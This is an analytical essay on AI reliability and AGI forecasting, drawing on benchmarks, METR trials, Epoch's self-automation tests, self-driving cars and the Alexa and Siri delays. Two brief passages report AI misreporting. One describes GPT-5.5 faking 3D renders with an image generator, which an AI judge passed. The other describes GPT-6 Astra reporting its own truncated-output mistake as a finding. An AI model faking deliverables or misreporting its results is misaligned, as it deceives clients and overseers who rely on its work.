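*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently AI models answer questions that most people can answer in a minute or two. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. The 544 questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers, who work at Google, put every question to 18 models six times. They calculated how often a model would answer all four versions correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row.

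The five best models got 96 to 98% of questions right on a single try, but averaged 86% on the stricter measure. The last column below shows what the stricter score would have been if each answer had the same independent chance of being right.

| Model | Right on one try | Right 16 times out of 16 | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
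| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The models did much better than they would have if their errors had been independent, because the errors were concentrated on particular questions. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the other half from questions that it got right only some of the time. Asking again can help only with the questions that a model sometimes gets right.

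A user would also find it hard to learn which questions to avoid, because failing one question only weakly predicted failing its near-copies. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models struggled with the same variant but had little trouble with the other three.

But the failure rates are far higher than a user would see on ordinary simple questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. People working with pen and paper also made mistakes, getting 90.8% of the original questions right even after the researchers had removed any that fewer than three in four people could solve. If errors were independent, a person with that accuracy would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time, though nobody tested people for this.

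The exam shows that the best models fail on different kinds of questions than people do, not that they are less reliable than people at easy tasks. Visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects or misjudging where an arrow points, made up 73% of the wrong answers, whereas people were most accurate on those questions. More reasoning barely helped with vision. When the researchers cut the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its consistency fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 on vision. These visual mistakes are an obstacle to using the models for jobs that depend on reading screens or drawings.

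### Why benchmarks overstate usefulness

Bouchard's complaint that benchmarks cover only what software can grade has some experimental support. In August 2025, METR reported a small experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. Its code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but none of it was good enough to add to the project as it stood, because documentation was missing or the code was hard to maintain. METR estimated that a developer would need 20 to 30 minutes to fix a solution that had passed, about a third of the time the whole task would take without AI.

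Benchmarks also give the model a clear goal and everything it needs. *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) compares two versions of OSWorld, a test of how well agents use ordinary computer programs. The typical task in the first version takes a person two minutes, and the best scores rose from about 30% in July 2025 to about 75% in June 2026. In OSWorld 2.0, the typical task takes a person 1.6 hours and moves between several programs. The best model at its launch, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 54.8% of the available partial credit but fully completed only 20.6% of tasks. Agents had the most trouble recovering hidden information, keeping track of many items, resolving contradictions and coping with requirements that changed halfway through, all of which an employee has to do in a normal week.

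Fodor also raised the problem of training that resembles the test. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) compare it to teaching a pupil to pass the SAT. Kelly and colleagues found that in 8% of wrong answers, the model either solved the well-known version of a puzzle whose key detail had been changed or accepted a false premise in the question.

A model that goes from 30% to 75% on short computer tasks really has improved, but people are wrong to read 75% as meaning that three quarters of the corresponding job is ready to hand over.

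### Paid freelance work

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* avoids most of these problems by using jobs that clients have already paid for. Its 240 projects come from freelancers on the website Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The headline score is the share of projects on which a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good.

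The best agent scored 2.5% at the launch in October 2025. In the latest results, from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (July 2026), Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. The top score rose sixfold in about eight months, but the best agent still failed five projects in six.

Some of the rise came from a better set-up. The first agents could spend up to $30 on a project. The default later rose to $50, and Fable 5 was allowed $150. The testers also added a second agent that reviews the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for changes. They found this especially useful because agents tend to overrate their own work. This review is the repair mechanism described above, and it improved the results without making them reliable.

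AI reviewers can miss failures that people catch. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. It also overrated Opus 4.8 by a factor of 2.3. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom as a 3D model and deliver realistic pictures of it. It built a crude model and faked the pictures with an image generator. The pictures would have looked excellent in a demonstration. Anyone who opened the 3D model could see the problem, but the AI judge couldn't reliably operate the software needed to open it.

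In the index, projects that took people longer were also no harder for the agents, which is not what one would expect if compounding errors caused most of the failures. The agents could not transcribe a piece of music, which a professional can do quickly, but they finished in minutes some programming that takes a person hours. On this kind of work, missing skills seem to matter more than the number of steps, so a lower error rate alone probably won't be enough, though a new model can gain a missing skill all at once.

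### Epoch's attempts to automate itself

Freelance projects come with a written brief, which many office tasks don't. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes a test from February 2026 in which the Epoch researcher Anson Ho asked the best agents to do tasks that he did regularly. The agents failed every task, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

In October, Epoch repeated the idea on a larger scale, having six models attempt 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements Epoch would set for a human employee. Hong and colleagues stress that 65% is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces.

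While running a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra gave them too little room to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported those failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A careful researcher might make the first mistake, but would probably notice that something was wrong when so many answers came back empty.

The newer models that Hong tested in November also fell short. But Epoch had already dropped the task of making basic charts from the test, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Epoch now partly automates basic chart-making in its daily work.

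If a task has ten requirements and the work must meet all of them, a model that meets each one 65% of the time, independently, produces acceptable work about 1% of the time. At 90% per requirement, this rises to 35%, and at 99% to 90%. We would therefore expect most of the improvement to bring almost no automation, and then a fairly small further improvement to bring a lot. Someone who looked only at the rubric score would overestimate how much work the model can take over, but they would underestimate early progress if they counted only finished tasks.

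### What happens when people use the tools

A product doesn't have to be reliable if a person checks its work, but checking takes time. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, and asking an AI to do it and checking the result takes 15 minutes. If the AI fails, the person does the task from scratch. The AI saves time on average if it succeeds on more than a quarter of tasks. If asking and checking take 40 minutes, it has to succeed on more than two thirds.

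In METR's 2025 trial, checking the AI's work may have taken more time than the AI saved. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 real tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI, which mostly meant the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks with AI took 19% longer, though the developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24% and still thought afterwards that it had cut it by 20%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and had to read and often repair those they accepted.

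The result applies to early-2025 tools and to people who knew their code extremely well and so had the least to gain from help. METR ran a larger follow-up from August 2025 with 57 developers. The ten from the first trial finished about 18% faster with AI, and the new recruits about 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought the true gain was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had left some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, so it probably missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most.

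The first trial's most durable lesson is that self-reports can be unreliable. Developers who had been slowed down thought they had sped up, and the gap between the perceived and actual change in their speed was roughly 40 percentage points. That is a good reason to discount, but not ignore, the informal polls in which Anthropic's staff reported working many times faster.

Customer support shows the opposite pattern in who benefits. *Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support agents at a software company as it introduced a tool that suggested replies during live chats. Agents with the tool resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and less skilled and less experienced agents resolved about 30% more. The best agents handled slightly more chats an hour, but the share of problems they resolved and their customers' satisfaction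 both fell slightly.

Bouchard found this underwhelming, and it looks like a tool that spreads what good employees already know. The best agents had little to learn from a system trained on their own chats. But the company introduced it in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so the study can't show whether current models could outdo the best agents. It does show how an unreliable system can become a useful product years before it can work alone, because the human agents read each suggestion and ignored the bad ones, which took seconds.

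Between these uses and full automation is a stage in which greater reliability saves little time, because a person still checks the work. In the example with 15 minutes of checking, raising the AI's success rate from 90% to 99% reduces the average time only from 21 minutes to about 16. The large saving comes when the person stops checking, and that is worthwhile only if the AI's remaining errors do less harm than the time saved is worth.

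### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars have gone from demonstration to product more slowly and more publicly than any other application of AI. In 1995 a team led by the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns took a Mercedes from Munich to Denmark, and the car drove itself for about 95% of the way. In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered a prize for crossing the Mojave Desert without a driver, and no vehicle got further than about seven miles. Five vehicles finished the following year's course, and in 2007 six finished a course laid out like a town, with traffic. Google started its self-driving project in 2009, and its successor Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2020.

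Karpathy has described how misleading the early self-driving demonstrations were. He told Patel in October 2025 that Waymo had given him a perfect ride around Palo Alto about a decade earlier. He explained that each extra "nine" of reliability, from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, takes about as much work as the one before. He thought his team at Tesla had got through two or three nines in roughly five years.

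Many companies ran out of money or patience before they had a reliable self-driving car. Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020, two years after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI in 2022. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet along a San Francisco street after another driver had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permit, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis after spending more than $10 billion.

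Waymo kept going, and by February 2026 it was giving over 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared its crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same cities. Waymo had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries (95% confidence interval: 39% to 99%) and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

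Bouchard reads this history as evidence against AGI. Driving is routine and most adults can learn it, so if AI can't do it everywhere after decades of work and enormous amounts of data, science and management must be much further away. Good safety figures don't answer this argument, because safety is only part of competence, and a car can avoid crashes by staying parked or, like Waymo's, by driving only where the company chooses. Bouchard also distrusted the industry's data, and had once paid someone with a relevant doctorate to analyse an earlier Waymo report. The analyst found too little in it to tell whether the cars were safer than people. Karpathy also said that self-driving was nowhere near finished, noting that Waymo had few cars and that people in remote centres helped them more than passengers might expect.

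One of Bouchard's readers drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. Waymo's cars do a paid job without a driver, and building them didn't require solving general intelligence first. The reader argued that, with enough investment, a system that needs far more practice than a person can still become safer than a human.

Evidence since 2025 partly supports that reader's view. The comparison with drivers in the same cities answers much of the complaint about easy roads. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 remote helpers were on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. These helpers advise the cars but don't steer them, and there are too few of them to be doing most of the driving.

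The service is still tiny, though. Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a driver by September 2025, which is about as far as Americans drive every 20 minutes. Human drivers have around one fatal crash every 80 million miles, so this is still too little driving to compare death rates with any confidence. Unusual events also still cause trouble. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars were designed to treat each junction as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote helper. One helper for every 43 cars would have been plenty if the requests had been independent, but so many came at once that the helpers fell behind and cars sat blocking the streets.

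How much of this carries over to AGI depends on why self-driving cars took so long. A mistake on the road can kill someone and nobody can undo it, whereas a software agent can usually try again. A company also has to build and clean each new robotaxi, but it can copy a software agent in minutes. Both differences should make progress faster in office work. Coding agents went from shaky demonstrations in 2024 to writing most of Anthropic's code by 2026, while self-driving cars took 13 years to get from the 2007 race to Waymo's first public service.

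But an AGI would have to handle every kind of office work, including jobs where errors are expensive and hard to spot, such as auditing a bank or advising on a lawsuit. Those jobs look more like driving than like coding. If automating them took 13 years from the release of GPT-4 in 2023, AI would be ready to do them in 2036. LEAP's definition, unlike Bouchard's, would let a system skip up to a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, which might exclude some of the hardest ones.

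### Is the gap closing?

Reliability is improving on every measure with more than one result. Between September and November 2026, the share of question families that OpenAI's leading model failed in *Humanity's First Exam* fell from 16.6% to 7.6%. Anthropic's failures fell from 50.3% with Claude Fable 5.1 to 26.3% with Claude Fable 5.2. On OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6%, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and takes about half the time per task. These are probably partial-credit scores, in which case the best score at the test's launch was 54.8%.

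The Remote Labor Index is the better guide because people judge complete pieces of work. The trends below assume that the odds of success keep growing at a steady rate. Fable 5's result raised the best odds about sevenfold in eight months, from 1:39 to about 1:5. Fable 5 had a much larger budget, so a second trend uses Opus 4.8, the next best model, instead.

| Score on the Remote Labor Index | Trend through Fable 5 | Trend through Opus 4.8 |
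|---|---|---|
| 50% | January 2027 | October 2027 |
| 90% | October 2027 | December 2028 |
| 99% | August 2028 | March 2030 |

Two points make a very weak trend, and the last few per cent may be the hardest, as they were for driving. But both lines pass 90% well before the end of 2030, so anyone who is nearly certain that AI won't be doing this work by then must expect the trend to slow sharply. Reaching 90% would not amount to AGI, because the index leaves out any project that requires talking to the client and includes nothing comparable to six months in one job.

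Karpathy's two or three nines in five years suggest a slower pace, of one nine every 20 to 30 months. An agent that now makes an uncorrected error on 1% of steps needs two more nines, or an error rate of 0.01%, to complete 99% of 100-step tasks. At that pace, it would get there between spring 2030 and the end of 2031. Whether the best agents can do long jobs by 2030 could therefore depend on whether their reliability at office work improves at the speed of self-driving or of coding.

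The failures of 2026 are weak evidence by themselves because both sides expected them. Suppose models had an 80% chance of failing Epoch's November test if AGI is coming by 2030, and a 97% chance if it isn't. Someone who gave AGI by 2030 a 20% chance before the test should lower that to about 17%.

The results for the end of 2027 should matter much more. If the best score on the Remote Labor Index is still below 30% by then, even though other benchmark scores have kept rising, Bouchard's view that benchmarks measure the wrong thing will look much stronger. A score above 80% would favour short timelines if Epoch were also handing over most of its test tasks and no longer checking the results. Anything in between would fit a later date, especially if each new nine of reliability were taking longer than the last.

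As a rough illustration, suppose a score below 30% is five times as likely if AGI will not arrive by 2030 as if it will. Such a score should lower a 20% forecast of AGI by 2030 to about 5%. Suppose also that a score above 80% is four times as likely if AGI will arrive by then as if it will not. That score should raise the same forecast from 20% to 50%.

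## What the delayed Alexa and Siri upgrades show

Amazon and Apple each took more than two years to widely release a new assistant that ran on language models after first showing it to the public, even though a voice assistant looks like one of the easiest places to turn a capable language model into a reliable product. Most requests are simple, such as setting a timer, playing a song, checking the weather, or turning on the kitchen lights. Both companies are among the richest in the world, and hundreds of millions of people already owned devices that ran Alexa or Siri.

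A sceptic can make a good argument from these delays. If language models were close to general intelligence, a rich company with strong reasons to hurry should have been able to build one into a voice assistant within months. Neither Amazon nor Apple could, so the models weren't close. The argument doesn't depend on benchmarks, which may overstate a model's ability, and slow adoption can't explain the delays, because customers already had the devices.

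That is hard to dispute as a judgement on the models of 2024. But people who expect AGI by 2030 don't think it existed in 2024, so the question is how much the delays should surprise them, which depends on what caused the delays.

### Alexa, September 2023 to February 2026

In September 2023 David Limp, then Amazon's head of devices, demonstrated a new Alexa to reporters. He asked how his favourite football team was doing. Alexa replied in a cheerful voice, then wrote a message reminding his friends to watch the next game. Amazon said American customers could soon try the new Alexa. The company had just put Rohit Prasad, Alexa's head scientist, in charge of its efforts to build AGI.

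Amazon went months without releasing the new Alexa. Goldman (2024), in *How Amazon blew Alexa’s shot to dominate AI*, interviewed more than a dozen former employees, one of whom said that the new Alexa had failed Amazon's own launch criteria. Amazon called their information dated. Del Rey (2024), in *Leaked Amazon documents identify critical flaws in the delayed AI reboot*, described internal documents from August to November 2024. Amazon had set and missed at least three dates that year for announcing the new Alexa. Testers had rated their satisfaction with it at 4.57 out of 7, below the target of 5.5.

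Amazon announced the product, now called Alexa+, in February 2025 and gave people access gradually. It opened the service to everyone in the United States on 4 February 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Expands Alexa+ AI Assistant to All US Users After Yearlong Rollout* (2026). That was about 28 months after Limp's demonstration. Canada followed in June 2026 and Japan in October.

In *Is a ‘pretty good’ Alexa+ good enough to pull off a comeback*, Del Rey (2025) describes using Alexa+ for a few weeks during early access. He found it "pretty good", far better at conversation than the old Alexa but no better than ChatGPT's voice mode. Ordering an Uber worked perfectly. Music was harder, and Alexa told him that Spotify was playing when it wasn't. Alexa could book tables only through OpenTable, so when he wanted a sushi restaurant that didn't use it, Alexa gave him the phone number instead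 of calling the restaurant as a human assistant would have.

Amazon (2026) reports that tens of millions of people joined the early-access programme, and that customers interact with Alexa+ more than twice as much as they did with the old version. Customers probably find Alexa+ more useful, though having to repeat requests would also increase interactions.

### Siri, June 2024 to September 2026

In June 2024 Apple showed a new Siri that could combine information from several apps to answer a question such as when someone's mother would land. Apple then delivered some of the AI features it had announced, such as custom emoji and writing help, where mistakes do little harm. Axios' *Delays cast a cloud over Apple Intelligence* pointed out that the delayed features had caused the most excitement because they used personal information. In March 2025 Apple postponed them to some time "in the coming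 year" and withdrew an advertisement for them. John Gruber, who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball, objected less to the delay than to Apple having "pitched a story that wasn't true".

In January 2026 Apple and Google (2026) announced that Apple would base its next models on Google's Gemini. Apple released the result, Siri AI, with iOS 27 on 14 September, 27 months after the first demonstration. Gizmodo noted that Apple was still calling it a beta and offering it only in English. Apple added more languages on 26 October.

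Reviewers liked the new Siri, some more than others. Smith (2026), in *iOS 27 preview*, called the July test version practical but plain. Christoffel (2026), in *iOS 27’s new Siri delivers in every single way I’d hoped for*, was much happier after using it for a month. Adorno (2026), in *iOS 27 Review*, found iOS 27 as a whole "refreshingly polished", and Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) reported that Siri was "actually capable" of answering complex questions. None of these articles measured how often Siri makes mistakes, so they are better evidence that people like it than that it is reliable.

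### What held them up

Hallucination, where a model presents something false as true, is the cause of the delays that counts most clearly against AI. Former employees told Goldman that hallucination made a wide release of Alexa risky. In February 2025, The Decoder's *Apple and Amazon grapple with generative AI's inherent unreliability* reported that wrong answers in tests had delayed Alexa again. The new Siri features worked only some of the time, partly because of software bugs.

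In mid-2024 a former Alexa manager said that, like Amazon's own model, even OpenAI's GPT-4o and the newest Gemini struggled to turn a spoken request into the exact instruction another program needs. *Just slap an LLM on the front end* argues that an assistant has to get every step right, so making fewer mistakes isn't enough.

Response time is also a limit of AI, but it matters much more for a smart speaker than for AGI. Amazon employees wrote in November 2024 that latency, the wait between a request and the reply, was still a "critical issue". Making a model larger or letting it reason for longer, the usual ways to improve accuracy, also tends to make it slower. People will wait a minute for a chatbot to write a report but not for a light to turn on, and none of the main definitions of AGI requires an answer within a second.

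AI can also be too expensive to run in a kitchen speaker while being easily cheap enough to meet Davidson's or LEAP's definition of AGI. 9to5Mac reports that Apple limits the use of some Siri AI features because they rely on powerful models on its servers, and that most paid iCloud+ plans include more use. If a person earning $20 an hour needed a minute to handle a request, the labor would cost about 33 cents. AI that did it for one cent would cost 3% as much, but at a billion requests a day, the company would still spend $3.65 billion a year on a service that many customers expect to get free.

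Much of the other trouble came from the old products. The original Alexa consisted of small models and thousands of handwritten rules, the sort of system Molla calls rigid but consistent in *Amazon and Apple are struggling with their AI voice assistants*. Amazon had to add open-ended conversation without losing that consistency. One former manager thought the company would have to run the old and new systems side by side for a while, but his superiors wanted to abandon the old one. In August 2024, Amazon planned to launch the new Alexa with just over 300 Skills, which are roughly Alexa's apps, while the old version had about 100,000. In addition, 3.8 million people had Echo speakers that couldn't run the new Alexa.

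Apple had the same problem. Siegler (2025) quotes former Apple executives who blamed bugs on fitting new models to the old Siri, which OpenAI didn't have to do because it built its assistant from scratch. Apple eventually started again too. Mike Rockwell, who had taken charge of Siri, said the company tore it down and rebuilt it (Christoffel, 2026, *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*).

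The problems with old software are still some evidence for the sceptic. A sufficiently general assistant could have learned to use each Skill from its instructions, as a new employee learns an office's software, and Amazon wouldn't have had to connect so many of them separately. Also, when one Alexa department trained the model further for its own purposes, the model's overall performance sometimes got worse. People don't usually forget how to work the lights when they learn about music, and Bouchard thinks this sort of weakness keeps current AI far from AGI.

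But much of what Goldman describes is ordinary corporate dysfunction. Alexa had 10,000 employees before its latest layoffs, in separate divisions for music, shopping, entertainment and the home. Each division had to work out its own arrangement with the team that made the language model. Managers gave that team two days or a week for tasks that needed far longer. In mid-2022, before ChatGPT, a data scientist tried to warn his superiors about generative AI but couldn't persuade them to change their plans. Former employees also said that Amazon put its cloud business first and that the team lacked the best chips. Amazon disputes both claims.

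Both companies also had unusually strong reasons to avoid mistakes. An assistant that gets 99.9% of a billion daily requests right fails a million times a day. That total depends on the number of customers as well as the quality of the AI. A start-up with the same model and a million daily requests would fail only a thousand times a day, and might launch without much worry. With either company, a household making ten requests a day would see a failure about once every hundred days.

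Amazon and Apple could also make their assistants worse for people who were already satisfied. Suppose the old Alexa carried out 99.5% of simple commands correctly and the new one managed 98%. At a billion commands a day, switching would raise daily failures from 5 million to 20 million, even if the new Alexa was much better at conversation. An employee cited by The Decoder said Amazon was particularly worried about losing customers' trust. Apple had already suspended its AI summaries of news notifications because some were wrong.

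Regulation explains one remaining delay. Siri AI came to Macs in the European Union but not to iPhones or iPads there. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) blames the EU's Digital Markets Act, saying regulators rejected all of the company's proposals for supporting rival assistants safely. Regulators may dispute that account, but since Siri AI works on Macs in the EU, it is clearly capable of working on iPhones there. Apple (2026) also held Siri AI back in China while it dealt with regulators. Holt (2026), in *Siri AI is here as Apple releases iOS 27, macOS Golden Gate*, reported that both problems remained at the September launch.

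No one can say exactly how much each cause contributed. Most plausibly, unreliable AI would have been enough to stop a wide launch in 2023 or 2024, and the old products and the companies' own failings explain much of the delay after that.

### Why other companies were quicker

The main reason to blame the companies for the later part of the delay is that their competitors weren't delayed. ChatGPT spread within weeks of its launch, and by February 2025, as The Decoder noted, it could hold a spoken conversation and discuss live video. Gemini had similar abilities and was already the default assistant on many Android devices. Google also had an old voice assistant to replace, but it had one of the best models in the world.

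ChatGPT is an imperfect comparison. Its early users mostly wanted text and could ignore a wrong answer, and they didn't rely on it for tasks like locking the front door. Its success shows that language models were ready for conversation in 2022, but a sceptic can still argue that they weren't ready to take actions.

The delays are partly evidence about companies that had fallen behind, whereas AGI forecasts depend on what the leading companies can do. Apple has more money than almost any other company and had been working on its own models for years. It still chose Google's Gemini, after what the two companies' joint statement calls "careful evaluation", because it concluded that Google's technology was the most capable foundation available. Amazon runs Alexa+ partly on models from Anthropic. In 2024, Amazon's own Alexa model had been trained on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words),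 while Meta had used 15 trillion for Llama 3.

Before the new Siri came out, a writer for 9to5Mac called the old one "embarrassingly bad". The writer had found Claude better than a legal professional at picking out the information the writer needed, and expected Siri to stay incompetent and then become competent very suddenly. This prediction was roughly right, as Apple released the new Siri only eight months after its announcement with Google, although it must have started rebuilding Siri earlier.

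The length of a delay also depends on when a company announces the product. If Apple had said nothing until June 2026, its customers would have waited 14 weeks for the new Siri instead of 27 months, and nobody would now cite the delay as evidence against AGI. Amazon demonstrated the new Alexa six months after Microsoft's chief executive reportedly called Alexa "dumb as a rock", so it had good reason to show the product before it was ready.

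### How far one delay should move a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance and then learns only that a large company's new assistant was about two years late.

Suppose ordinary trouble, such as tangled software or feuding departments, would cause a delay half the time whether or not AGI is coming by 2030. Suppose also that unreliable AI would independently cause one 20% of the time if AGI is coming by then and 60% of the time if it isn't. The assistant is on time only if it avoids both problems, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 if AGI is coming and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 if it isn't. The probability of a delay is therefore 0.6 if AGI is coming and 0.8 if it isn't.

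The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. This lowers the odds of AGI by 2030 from 1:4 to 0.75:4, so the forecast falls from 20% to about 16%.

The forecast changes little because ordinary trouble delays so many upgrades. If it delayed none, the ratio would be one third and the forecast would fall to about 8%. If it delayed nine in ten, the ratio would be 0.96 and the forecast would be about 19%.

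People from inside Amazon have named unreliable AI as one cause of the delay, which tells the forecaster more than the delay alone. This would justify using the ratio of one third if unreliability like Alexa's had only a 20% chance given AGI by 2030, but that estimate is probably much too low. AGI could arrive by the end of 2030 even if models couldn't reliably operate a light switch in 2024, since models can improve a great deal in six years. On ARC-AGI-3 they did so in a few months. If the chance were instead 70% given AGI by 2030 and 90% otherwise, the ratio would be 0.78 and the forecast would again be about 16%.

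People will disagree about the 70%. Someone who expects AI to improve slowly and steadily would put it lower, because a technology six years from AGI should then already handle simple household requests well. It would be higher for people who expect automated AI research to speed up progress shortly before AGI.

The next table shows what other choices would do to three different starting forecasts.

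| Chance of a delay if AGI is coming by 2030 | Chance of a delay if it isn't | New forecast, from 5% | From 20% | From 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 80% | 4.7% | 19% | 48% |
| 60% | 80% | 3.8% | 16% | 43% |
| 40% | 80% | 2.6% | 11% | 33% |
| 20% | 90% | 1.2% | 5% | 18% |
| 4% | 100% | 0.2% | 1% | 4% |

Lowering the probability of AGI by 2030 from 20% to 1% takes evidence that is about 25 times more likely if AGI isn't coming by then than if it is. Because a probability can't exceed 100%, the delay could justify that drop only if it had at most a 4% chance in a world that gets AGI by 2030. Amazon would then have been at least 96% likely to deliver roughly on time in such a world. Its music and lighting departments couldn't agree on how to train a model, so 96% is very hard to believe. Getting from 20% to Bouchard's 0.1% would take evidence 250 times more likely without AGI.

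We can check this reasoning by supposing that Amazon had released the new Alexa on time. If a delay is evidence against AGI by 2030, an on-time launch would have been evidence for it. Under the original inputs, an on-time launch had a 40% chance if AGI is coming by 2030 and a 20% chance if it isn't. That ratio of 2 would have raised the forecast from 20% to 33%.

Few sceptics would have accepted such a large increase. Most would have said, reasonably, that a speaker that can chat about football is a long way from general intelligence. But then the delay can't lower their forecast much either, because the two possible forecasts, weighted by the probability of each outcome, have to average 20%. The original inputs put the overall chance of a delay at 76%, so if a punctual launch would have raised the forecast only to 22%, the delay can lower it only to 19.4%.

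### Why Siri adds little to Alexa

Siri's delay counts as a second piece of evidence of the same strength only if it is independent of Alexa's. In that case, the two likelihood ratios of 0.75 would multiply to 0.56, which would lower a 20% forecast to about 12%.

But Amazon and Apple were attempting nearly the same thing in the same years. Their models had similar weaknesses, and both companies had an old assistant to replace and were under pressure to respond to ChatGPT. Anyone who knew why Alexa was late should have expected Siri to be late too. Suppose that, given Alexa's delay, the chance of Siri's delay was 85% if AGI is coming by 2030 and 90% if it isn't. The ratio for Siri is then only 0.94, and the two delays together lower the forecast to 15%.

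Even that update may be too large, since people choose Alexa and Siri as examples because they were late. A fair sample of assistants from those years would also include ChatGPT's voice mode and Gemini. With the inputs used for Alexa, a single punctual launch has a ratio of 2, which would more than cancel both delays. That number shouldn't carry much weight, because OpenAI had no old assistant to delay its launch. Still, leaving out the products that arrived sooner can reverse the direction of the update.

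### How to count the eventual releases

A forecaster who lowered an estimate because of the delays should also count the eventual releases as evidence. They are fairly weak evidence, because almost everyone expected them sooner or later. Suppose that a wide release of both assistants by the end of 2026 had a 95% chance if AGI is coming by 2030 and an 85% chance if it isn't. The ratio of these chances, 1.12, would raise a 15% forecast to between 16 and 17%. Without both releases, the ratio would have been one third and the forecast would have dropped to about 6%, a much larger change.

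The releases also show that better models and a couple of years of engineering could overcome the problems of 2023 and 2024, but not that AI can do anybody's job. Del Rey found Alexa+ about as good at conversation as products that other companies already sold, and the reviews of Siri don't suggest that it surpasses them either.

The delays may be more useful for estimating how long a new ability takes to reach customers. LEAP's definition of AGI requires a system that people can buy. If such a system took as long as Alexa+ to go from demonstration to general sale, a laboratory would have to demonstrate it by August 2028 to have it on sale by the end of 2030. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because AI laboratories usually sell access to their models directly and don't have 100,000 Skills to preserve. The lag doesn't matter for the AI Futures Project's top-expert-dominating AI, which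 doesn't have to be for sale.

### When a late product is good evidence

AI companies will miss more launch dates before 2030. Some of those delays could be much stronger evidence than Alexa's or Siri's, depending on the answers to a few questions.

1. Was the company using one of the best models available? If it wasn't, the delay may only show that the company is behind.
2. Could it start from scratch? Old software and old customers can slow down a product that the AI itself is ready for.
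3. Did competitors fail as well? If one of them sells something equivalent, the technology can't be what is missing.
4. How close is the date of the forecast? Models that can't do a simple job in 2029 are a much bigger problem for AGI by 2030 than models that couldn't do one in 2024.
5. Would success have raised the forecast? If it wouldn't have, failure shouldn't lower it.
6. Did someone pick the product before knowing whether it would be late?

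Alexa and Siri do badly on most of these. The product in Patel's even bet, AI that can do a small business's taxes by 2028, would do much better. He chose the task in advance, any leading laboratory could attempt it from scratch with its best model, and success would impress many sceptics. Suppose the chance that nobody has such a product by the end of 2028 is 15% if AGI will arrive by 2030 and 60% if it won't. If nobody has one by then, someone who still gave AGI by 2030 a 20% chance should lower it to about 6%.

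## What slow adoption across the economy shows

If AI could do most cognitive work as well as people and for less money, companies would have a strong incentive to use it. Erdil estimated that people earn about $20 trillion a year from work they could do remotely. A company that could buy the same work at half the price would undercut its competitors, who would have to copy it or lose customers. Output and profits would rise, and many office workers would have to find other work. Very little of this had happened by late 2026, so sceptics conclude that AI can't do most cognitive work.

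They are right about the AI of 2026, and most people who expect AGI by 2030 would agree. Slow adoption counts against AGI in 2030 only if it comes from weaknesses in the technology that last another four years.

### Use, profits and jobs in 2026

In the Census Bureau's latest figures, 25.0% of American workplaces use AI, Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy*, put the share at about 18% for the end of 2025. The latest figure is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms predicted six months earlier. Surveys of executives give much higher numbers. In one four-country survey, 69% of businesses reported using AI, according to American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Part of the difference is probably that the Census Bureau counts every workplace equally, whether it is a hairdresser's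 or a car plant.

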